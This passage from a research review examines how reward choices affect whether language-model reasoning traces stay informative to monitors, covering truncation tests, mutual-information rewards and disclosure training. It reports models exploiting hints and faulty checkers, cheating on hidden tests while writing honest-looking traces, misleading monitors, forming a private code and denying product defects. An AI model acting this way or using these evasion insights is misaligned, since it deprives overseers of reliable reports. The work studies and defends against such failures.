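Rewarding correctness can instead increase the doubt a model expresses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the model that lost most of its distinct openings also began to write "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3. A fall in variety therefore doesn't by itself show that doubt has disappeared.

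But frequent doubt isn't necessarily useful. When the researchers made the untrained model write "Wait" whenever that word was among its five most likely next tokens, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model's hesitations came at better moments. In one successful response, "Wait" came just after a total and introduced a reminder to check for double counting.

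### What a monitor may lose

In the experiments, confidence rewards made transition words rarer and, in several models, eventually lowered accuracy. The experiments did not test whether a monitor reading the traces caught less, so the losses described below are inferences.

Readers can use expressed doubt to decide which steps to check. In the polynomial example, the final trace was short and orderly but wrong, and nothing marked the faulty line. A monitor that can redo the arithmetic would still catch the error, but on a problem too hard for it, the monitor would have to rely more on the model's expressed uncertainty.

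Reconsideration can also reveal what influenced an answer. A model that works out one answer and then writes "but the professor said D" has revealed the hint. If it chose D at once, the same influence might not appear in the trace. A similar sentence might show a model weighing an instruction against an easier way to get the reward. Confidence rewards discourage wavering in general, including sentences like these.

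An overseer can also ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. If training has made the model settle on one answer even where it is usually wrong, agreement no longer provides much evidence that the answer is right. A reward for stating uncertainty accurately might restore some of this information, but greater consistency alone does not.

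### Fewer wrong routes

Much of the variety in a base model's answers consists of different mistakes. The base model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, and at most one of them could be right. A person who asks once doesn't benefit from a model's ability to find the solution on its two-hundredth try, especially if they can't recognise it. Reasoning that takes fewer routes may also be easier to monitor, which would fit the finding that monitorability rose as entropy fell under correctness rewards. On this view, the polynomial example supports stopping training at step 40.

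If the benefit comes from sharpening, it may not require training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) leave the model unchanged and sample from a sharpened version of its distribution. This version raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescales the results. Lowering the temperature is different because it sharpens each next-token choice without accounting for what may follow.

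Suppose a model can give four responses. One opens with "a" and has a probability of 0.40, and the other three open with "b" and have a probability of 0.20 each. If sampling squares the probability of the opening alone, "b" is the more likely opening, with a weight of 0.36 against 0.16. If it squares the probability of each whole response, as Karan and Du's power sampling does, "a" is more likely, with a weight of 0.16 against 0.12. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely line of reasoning over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

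Computing these probabilities for every possible response is impractical, so the method approximates them. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that favours the more probable text. It repeats the rewriting and selection ten times before starting the next block. On MATH500, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

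The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Power sampling also preserved the model's coverage on that test. With power sampling, pass@k was higher than the correctness-trained model's for every k above 1 and matched the original model's at large k. This kind of sharpening can preserve a rare answer if at least one of the traces leading to it is fairly probable.

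Power sampling puts no training pressure on the traces, but it selects among them and can make rare remarks, including revealing ones, much rarer. An overseer could at least switch the sampler off and read ordinary samples from the same model, which isn't possible after training has changed the weights.

The gains were smaller in a later test on a newer model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after correctness training. Power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, while ordinary sampling solved 408. On AIME problems, it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

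The same researchers then tested which of the correctness-trained model's token choices mattered. They let the base model write each response, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This produced most of the trained model's gain in accuracy while avoiding most of its loss in variety. Accuracy on the 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and the responses had 9.7 distinct openings per problem. In a larger run, this method solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

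Every substituted response began with "Alright", and that word alone raised the base model to 13.2%. Using the trained model's tokens at the later points of disagreement added another 5.2 points. Making the base model commit to its own most likely tokens instead, under the same rule, added only 1.5 points.

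## Whether the written reasoning still determines the answer

A model that gives the same answer on nearly every attempt may still write several hundred words of reasoning first. If it would have given that answer whatever it had written, an overseer can't learn from the reasoning where the answer came from. An answer that rarely changes can't vary much with the reasoning, but the model may still need to write the reasoning to reach it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to cut the reasoning short or alter it.

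### The information a trace can provide

Let X be the question, Z the trace and O the model's output. The information that the trace provides about the output, beyond what the question already gives, is the conditional mutual information:

I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

H(O|X) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(O|X,Z) is the uncertainty left after reading it. Both are in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

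Suppose the model answers yes or no, and is equally likely to write either of two traces. After one trace it answers yes with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. Yes and no are equally likely overall, so H(O|X) is 1 bit. Reading the trace leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the trace provides 0.53 bits of information about the answer. If training makes the model answer yes 99% of the time, H(O|X) falls to 0.08 bits, and the trace can't provide more than that. The limit is a little higher with more than two possible answers, such as 0.15 bits if 100 other answers share the remaining 1% equally.

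Majority-vote and confidence rewards tend to lower this limit because they make a model's answers more uniform. A correctness reward does the same on questions the model learns to answer reliably.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that an ideal monitor gains from reading the trace only if this quantity is above zero. A value above zero isn't enough by itself, because a trace could reveal which programming style the model is about to use but not whether the code will cheat on the tests. They also point out that a trace can be informative because it contains part of the answer or explains an answer after the fact. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

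Low mutual information between the written reasoning and the answer doesn't prove that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. A model might answer 408 to 17 × 24 on 99% of attempts because it works through the multiplication correctly each time. The mutual information is then close to zero, since nearly every trace leads to the same answer. Yet the model might fail if a researcher deleted its working.

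A settled answer can also come with an accurate explanation. If a model cheats on 1% of attempts and the trace reveals it every time, a monitor could catch every case, even though the trace provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. The ideal monitor in the proof also has access to the model's exact probabilities. If the model always cheats on a particular task, that monitor can predict the cheating from the task alone, so the trace adds no information. A real overseer doesn't know in advance that the model will cheat and could learn it from the trace.

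### Trace length with short and long answers

The clearest measurements of reasoning traces disappearing come from training with likelihood rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on four datasets. Two of these, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain math problems with short answers that a program can check. The answers in NuminaProof (theorems with written proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions with sample responses) are mostly long and can't be checked this way.

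The table shows the results for Llama on MATH, with accuracy in percent and trace length in tokens. For greedy accuracy, the model always chose the most likely token when it wrote the answer. For sampled accuracy, it drew each token according to its probability.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 327 |
| Correctness reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 321 |
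| Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 299 |
| Probability reward | 44.2 | 41.4 | 314 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5 |

Reasoning was useful here, since the model that learned to answer without it got only 14.4%. Under the log-probability reward, reasoning traces became shorter early in training and then recovered. The model trained with this reward matched the one trained with the correctness reward under greedy decoding, but did worse when it sampled its answers.

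Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the logarithm, which heavily penalizes a model for giving the right answer a tiny probability. A model trained with this reward therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. In this respect the reward discourages overconfidence, unlike a reward for confidence itself.

The reasoning traces almost disappeared on long proofs. The next table gives Llama's results on NuminaProof. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the reference proofs a higher probability. The lengths include a few formatting tokens, so even fine-tuning without reasoning has a length of 5.

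| Training | Trace length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 3.62 |
| Log-probability reward | 9 | 3.04 |
| Average token probability reward | 9 | 3.05 |
| JEPO | 34 | 3.04 |
| Probability reward | 470 | 3.62 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 5 | 3.04 |

With the log-probability reward, the training had in effect become ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs, and the model did exactly as well as it did with that method. The plain probability reward preserved the traces, but the model learned nothing from it, as expected with such long answers. Under the log-probability reward, Qwen's traces shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and Llama's traces on Alpaca shrank from 134 to 14.

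Another measurement suggests that the long traces hadn't helped much with the proofs in the first place. Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed the log-probability per token of the reference answer after a single trace, then after averaging the answer's probability over 32 traces. The two figures differ only if some traces make the answer more likely than others do. With the probability reward on MATH, they were −1.97 and −1.32. On proofs, where traces were still about 470 tokens long, they were −1.2859 and −1.2850. That is a difference of about half a nat over a 500-token proof, so it mattered very little which trace the model had written.

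### Why the traces disappeared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for why the traces shrink. To look for one, they sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems. Among traces for the same problem, longer ones tended to go with a lower log-probability of the right answer, both on proofs and on MATH. Reinforcement learning compares traces for the same problem, so this pattern would favour shorter ones from the start. On MATH, length had a slightly positive correlation with plain probability, and traces didn't shrink under that reward.

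This explains why traces shortened early, but not why they recovered on MATH and never did on proofs. Forcing the model to keep its traces long didn't help, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that long traces take longer to improve because training has to identify which of many tokens contributed to the reward. If that were the reason, short traces would do better only until the long ones caught up, so keeping traces long should have helped.

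Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a model may reason in its internal layers while it writes a long answer, whereas a short answer has too few tokens for this. They propose testing this with answers of intermediate length. If they are right, the likelihood reward removes the trace because the model can reason while writing the answer instead. Losing the trace may matter little for proofs, since a proof lays out its own steps. But an email or a business plan can be just as long without showing how the model decided what to write.

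The researchers tried three remedies. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, both kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less probable. The third remedy addressed a problem in the untrained model, which assigned the right proof a lower probability after a trace than directly after the question. The researchers had the model write traces, then trained it to give the reference proofs after those traces without training the traces themselves. Reinforcement learning from that starting point left traces of about 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity still only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

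Tang and colleagues did beat fine-tuning on proofs with JEPO, using both an 8B and a 70B model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to training that lasted about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The 8B run used 128 questions per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. So reasoning may help with long answers after enough training, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the written reasoning remained. Much of the gain also came from directly training the model to write the reference proofs. Without that part of the update, progress levelled off at a worse score.

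### Early commitment to an answer

A trace can also keep its full length but have little influence on the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call it premature confidence when a model commits to an answer early and uses the rest of the trace to justify it. They test for this by cutting a finished trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they sample several immediate answers from the model and record how often these match its answer after the full trace.

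If agreement climbs from 12% to 99% along the trace, the model seems to have worked out its answer as it wrote, but if agreement is already 95% before the model has written anything, the trace can't have had much influence on the answer. Gai and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between agreement and position in each trace, and classify the trace as premature if the correlation is below 0.4.

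They applied this test to two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions and had another model, o3-mini, check each statement in the traces for reasoning flaws. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace.

| Questions | Premature | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
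| MuSR (mysteries and allocation puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on CSQA. On MuSR it is small enough that the order reverses at some other cutoffs. Wrong answers don't fully explain the CSQA result, because the difference remained when Gai and colleagues looked only at correct answers. With the cutoff at 0.5, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the premature traces with correct answers and 3.7% of the gradual ones. DeepSeek-R1 checked the same CSQA traces and found a smaller difference than o3-mini, flagging 30.0% of premature traces and 20.4% of gradual ones at the original cutoff.

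The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. One question asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model reasoned that murder causes a person to go to jail rather than preventing it, but then chose "go to jail". An overseer who read only the reasoning would expect a different answer.

The flaw labels aren't always convincing, though. In another example, the question asks which idea James would not like. The model writes that he would probably favour one option and then picks a different one. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the answer looks consistent with the reasoning, since an idea he favours can't be the one he dislikes.

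Committing to an answer early also isn't a fault in itself. A model that knows the capital of Australia can give the answer at once and then explain it accurately. The truncation test shows that the model didn't need the trace to reach its answer, but an overseer still has to check whether the explanation is true.

### Premature confidence under correctness rewards

Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence also develops under ordinary correctness rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with such a reward on the number puzzle Countdown. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation.

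The researchers asked one of these versions to put its thinking into words. It solved 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a version that normally reasoned at length. The monitor found 169 flaws in its reasoning and 2 in the other version's. In one case the model correctly wrote that four ones add up to 4, but its final equation included a zero that wasn't among the puzzle's numbers. Training had evidently left it with little ability to produce reasoning that led to its answers, so an overseer can't rely on recovering the missing trace by asking for it.

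Part of the difference may come from one version having learned the puzzle better. The truncation test is also harder to interpret on Countdown than on the four sets of questions, because here Gai and colleagues measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer. A trace that is wrong throughout shows no upward trend, so the method labels it premature even if the model never settled on an answer. They classify 55% of the forced traces as premature, but 41% of the answers were wrong, so some of these traces may just be failures to solve the puzzle.

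Gai and colleagues found that hard problems encourage early commitment, even though guessing shouldn't work on them. In their explanation, whether a model learns to commit early depends on how much gradual reasoning improves accuracy and how often the model already reasons that way. On hard problems it rarely does, so a correctness reward has few examples to reinforce. Among untrained Qwen3 models answering chemistry questions, premature confidence also became more common as model size increased from 1.7B to 4B to 8B.

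Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty on monitorability. Scores fell as logic puzzles got larger, and were lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. They suspect that a model uses a hint without saying so when it can't derive the answer itself. If so, traces are least dependable on hard problems, where an overseer most needs them, even without any reward for confidence.

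### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues used the truncation test to build a reward they call progressive confidence shaping. During training, the trainer cuts each trace at six points and measures how often the model would give the correct answer from each. It multiplies these six rates by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, then subtracts a multiple of their sum from the advantage that GRPO computed from correctness, so a negative sum increases the advantage.

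Suppose the six numbers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The total is −0.68, so the trace earns a bonus. If all six are 1, because the model could answer correctly from the start, the total is 0. It is also 0 if the model never gets the answer. The method therefore rewards a rise in accuracy along the trace, while early certainty earns neither a bonus nor a penalty.

The weights also favour a late rise. A trace that reaches the answer in its first fifth and spends the rest checking it totals −0.5, while one that reaches it just after halfway totals −0.9. A model could exploit this by putting irrelevant text before the decisive steps, but the gains in accuracy suggest that the model mostly learned something more useful.

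On a hard version of Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.1% with the new method and 19.1% with ordinary correctness training, although the second figure is about 30% in an appendix to the paper. The share of flawed traces fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

Part of the gain comes from partial credit, because a response with a wrong final answer can still receive some reward if the model would have answered correctly partway through. To separate this from the effect on early commitment, Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to responses that ended correctly. Accuracy on the hard version was still 24 points higher than with ordinary training.

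The improvements were smaller on other tasks. Qwen3-8B went from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 32.2% to 35.1% on hard mathematics problems. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (43.3%) instead of 11 (36.7%).

They also tested whether the mathematics model acknowledged misleading hints more often. It did so in 22.2% of its traces on AIME problems, up from 15.2% with ordinary training, and in 8.2% on a harder version of GSM8K, up from 5.4%. Most traces still didn't mention the hint. The detector looked for certain patterns of wording, so it can't establish whether the hint affected the answer.

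The trainer checks every shortened trace against the correct answer, although the paper describes its method as needing no external labels. So the method isn't an alternative for problems without an answer key. It also rewards a model for early uncertainty, which a reward for low entropy throughout the trace would discourage.

### Early certainty as a sign of shortcuts

Early commitment can also help an overseer find traces that hide a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reached accepted answers through three kinds of shortcut. In one setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. In another, they trained the model on problems whose index number was secretly the answer. In the third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5.

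They counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty checker. At the end of each reasoning step, they made the model start its final answer and measured the entropy of the next token. Models that took shortcuts tended to become certain early, while models that solved the problem themselves tended to become certain more gradually.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well this separates the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut trace scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it was 0.78 with the professor's hint, 0.87 with the hidden index and at least 0.90 with the faulty checker. On programming problems it was between 0.64 and 0.77, perhaps because the longer answers make it harder to tell from one token what the model has settled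 on.

Having GPT-4o read the traces worked less well. With the hidden index, it had an F1 score of 0.62 on mathematics, compared with 0.90 for the entropy method. (F1 combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were right.) The comparison somewhat favours the entropy method, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its threshold on similar examples but gave GPT-4o only a prompt. Even so, plausible traces evidently left out much of what had happened. Asking the models how sure they were didn't help either, since they usually expressed less confidence when they had taken a shortcut.

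All of these models had been given hints or trained on some form of correctness reward. If a confidence reward also made a model certain early in its reasoning on ordinary problems, honest traces would look more like shortcut traces and this method would be less accurate.

### Confidence in words and confidence in answers

Premature confidence concerns the answer, whereas most confidence rewards depend on how predictable the words of the trace are. A model can have either one without the other. If it computes 3 to the power of 13 by repeated multiplication, it may predict each line almost with certainty from the line before. Its token entropy is then low, but if a researcher stops it after three lines, it probably can't give 1,594,323. A model that has already accepted a professor's answer might justify it in many different ways, so its words are hard to predict even though its answer is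 fixed.

A reward such as self-certainty therefore doesn't directly favour committing to an answer early, but it could do so indirectly, because repeating a settled answer is more predictable than comparing alternatives. Models trained with confidence rewards write words such as "wait" less often, which would fit this explanation, but a model can also stop writing those words because it has learned to carry out a method without stopping to reconsider.

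Measuring average certainty won't show whether the written reasoning still determines the answer. Lu and colleagues found that training on self-certainty made certainty more uneven among the tokens of a response, even as the average rose. A higher average could come from the answer, the calculations or predictable filler. RLSF instead scores only the answer and measures confidence after the trace is complete, so a model earns the same reward whether it became certain in the first line or the last.

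### Direct evidence on confidence rewards

A limited search found no study that trained a model on self-certainty or low entropy and then measured how faithful or monitorable its traces were. The nearest evidence is from Xiong and colleagues, who found that lower entropy was linked to higher monitorability under correctness rewards. This doesn't show whether lowering entropy directly would make traces easier to monitor or only make the model settle on its answer sooner.

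An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two copies of one model, one with a self-certainty reward and the other with a correctness reward. The versions compared should have similar accuracy and trace length, since both affect how a trace looks to a monitor. Truncation tests would show how early in the trace each copy's answer matches its final one. If the self-certainty copy had only learned smoother wording, this should happen at about the same point in both copies, and changing the conclusion of a trace should change their answers equally often. A hint test on the same versions would show whether a monitor could still tell what had influenced the answer.

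## Whether a different reward can keep reasoning informative

A trainer can use a model's confidence without simply rewarding the model for being more certain. Some researchers reward a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right. Others reward it for how much the reasoning trace affects the output, so a model that would have given the same output after any trace gets no reward, however certain it is.

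### Correctness plus a Brier score

A correctness reward gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and it gives an admission of ignorance no more than a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages overconfident guessing. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

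c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard way to judge forecasts.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.09 at 0.3. A model with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.27 if it stated a confidence of 0.9 and +0.09 if it stated 0.3.

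The average reward is always highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being right. It is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. Under it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average even if the model stated its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

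Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from about two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
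|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other tests, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

In a second run, on mathematics, RLCR again matched the correctness reward's accuracy and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that began with supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

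An RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write a similar analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

They also tried using the correctness-trained model's token probabilities as its confidence, averaging them over the final answer. The calibration error was 0.36, because the model had usually reached an answer in its trace and was nearly certain by the time it wrote the final answer. This near-certainty is a problem for methods such as RLSF that reward confidence in the answer alone. On HotpotQA, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence (an AUROC of 0.72 against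 0.69), but on mathematics they were barely better than chance, at 0.52.

An overseer can use calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check, but not to find out where an answer came from. A model that copies hints that are right three times in four could learn to state a confidence of 0.75 and receive the best available reward without ever mentioning the hints.

### Rewarding the difference a trace makes

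Anwar and colleagues turn the mutual information between trace and output into a reward. For each question x, the model writes 16 traces, each followed by an output. The score for trace z_i and its output o_i is

log p(o_i|x,z_i) − log [(1/16) Σ_k p(o_i|x,z_k)]

The first term is the output's log-probability after its own trace. The second uses the output's probability averaged over all 16 traces, which estimates how likely the output is when the trace isn't known.

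In a simplified group of four traces, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the score is ln(0.8/0.25), or 1.16. If the output has the same probability after all four traces, the score is 0, whether that probability is 0.8 or 0.99. Like progressive confidence shaping, this reward gives nothing for certainty that was there from the start. Anwar and colleagues also divide the score by the output's length and cap it.

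This reward measures the probability of the model's own output, rather than that of a reference answer as a likelihood reward does. It needs no answer key, but a wrong output can score as high as a right one, so Anwar and colleagues add it to a reward for the task. Unlike in *RLPR*, the subtracted term differs between responses, because each response has its own output.

One drawback of this method is that a model gets no reward if it reaches the same correct answer every time, even if it needed the reasoning. The method is better suited to tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as programming. It would also conflict with a confidence reward on tasks with a single correct answer, because it needs outputs that differ from trace to trace.

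Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with loopholes, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In programming, the model could pass the visible tests without solving the problem. In mathematics, the checker accepted some wrong answers. The third task was translating theorems into the formal language Lean, and the reward depended only on whether the translation compiled. Some runs also rewarded the model when a monitor reading its trace judged it honest.

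Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even without that reward. The traces read like genuine attempts, but the outputs exploited the loophole. When Anwar and colleagues also added the mutual-information reward, the programming model stopped exploiting the loophole, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model exploited it less. On programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when they directly rewarded traces that led it to the right verdict, a method that requires knowing which outputs exploit the loophole.

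They also had GPT-5.4-mini rate how fully each trace explained its output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding mutual information to a reward based only on the task and the monitor's approval raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 in programming, from 0.97 to 2.47 in Lean, and from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics. The mathematics traces rated 3.27 came from a model that had learned to mislead the monitor, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that a trace is honest.

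As with likelihood rewards, text that only the model can interpret would score well. Anwar and colleagues looked for such text in a separate test that rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for reasoning the monitor couldn't follow. In one of five runs, the model developed something close to a private code. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model became much worse at the task. Computing the score with another model's probabilities should discourage such codes, but Anwar and colleagues didn't try this.

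### A separate training stage

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same estimate in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for correct answers or for a monitor's verdict. One of its two changes is to cap the scores in each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the less informative traces.

Second, it limits how far the outputs after a given trace can move from what the original model would have written after that trace. If "apply the general formula" used to lead to a general program, the model can't easily turn the phrase into a signal for something else. The model can still write different traces.

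The hardest test began with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while describing a real solution. The table gives results on new problems, in percent.

| Training | Cheats | Fully correct | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
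| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The full method raises g-mean squared from about 0.01 to 0.36. This is better than guessing, but the monitor still misses more than 60% of the cheating. Longer traces alone explain little of the gain. Without the limit on outputs, many solutions became neither cheating nor correct.

In another experiment, the starting model wrote code after reading the retrained model's traces. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% after reading its own, so nearly all of the improvement came from the written reasoning.

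The method also worked on a customer-service model, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor predicted from part of a trace whether the response would be safe, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose by 5 to 11 points.

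Some results got worse. On StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, the lower of the monitor's F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses fell from 57.7% to 53.9%. Unsafe responses also became rarer, which by itself tends to lower F1. On SCRUPLES, a set of ethical judgments, traces nearly doubled in length. The share of passages that noticeably changed the probability of the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%, so an overseer would have to read more text to find the reasoning that mattered.

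### Rewarding disclosure

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to describe how an addition to the prompt affected them. This approach is more targeted than mutual information, which doesn't depend on any particular kind of behaviour. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ only in such an addition, which could be further evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or an incentive to deceive.

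They tried three methods. In the first, a copy of the model writes responses under private guidance that tells it to explain the role of the addition, and the model trains on those responses without seeing the guidance. In the second, the model writes its own traces and learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that has the guidance. The third is reinforcement learning, in which a judge checks separately whether the answer did what the addition called for and whether the model said so in its trace. The reward is 4 if both are true, -2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

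This scheme rewards the model for being open about misconduct, but as a side effect it may also reward the misconduct itself. When the addition asks for a wrong or deceptive answer, the model earns a reward of 4 for complying openly and nothing for ignoring the request.

Fu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the monitor's score. The usual correction for answers that the model would have given anyway assumes that as many of the monitor's flags as possible fell on answers the hint caused, while the lower bound assumes that as few as possible did. In the earlier example from Guan and colleagues, the monitor flagged 60% of the D answers, and the usual correction gave 0.85. The lower bound assigns as many flags as possible to the 29% of D answers that the hint may not have caused, which leaves (0.600 − 0.294) ÷ 0.706, or 0.43.

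They trained Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B with each method and tested them with three monitors, which makes 27 combinations. The generous score improved in all 27 and the strict one in 26. The gains varied widely. Mistral's strict score rose from 36.6 to 61.6 out of 100 with reinforcement learning and GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, while one of Qwen3.5-9B's generous scores rose by only 0.01.

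These averages include sizeable declines on some tasks. On logic problems with a suggested answer, Qwen3.5-4B's generous score rose by 12.5 points after the second method, while its strict score fell by 6.2. A researcher who used only the usual score would have counted this result as a clear success.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone. When a model writes its answer, it can draw on the prompt directly as well as on the trace, so ordinary training can strengthen a shortcut from prompt to answer that the trace never shows. They tried four ways of weakening that shortcut during the GRPO update:

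- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the trainer computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves the prompt visible but stops the model from learning through that direct connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the computation at the trace's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it becomes less useful.

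They first trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention hints much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. The count of mentions is crude because it includes any trace that contains the hinted number, even if the model only wrote it down as its result. For a better test, they changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. The prompt's influence grew steadily under ordinary training, while with three of the four methods the trace had at least about as much influence as the prompt.

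Disclosure improved in code repair too, but behaviour didn't. Every version of Gemma3-4B learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones, often because it stored the expected answers in a table. With ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed this, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three methods made disclosure much more common.

These changes could in principle accompany any reward, including self-certainty, though that reward would still favour predictable wording.

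### Learning the measure instead of the behaviour

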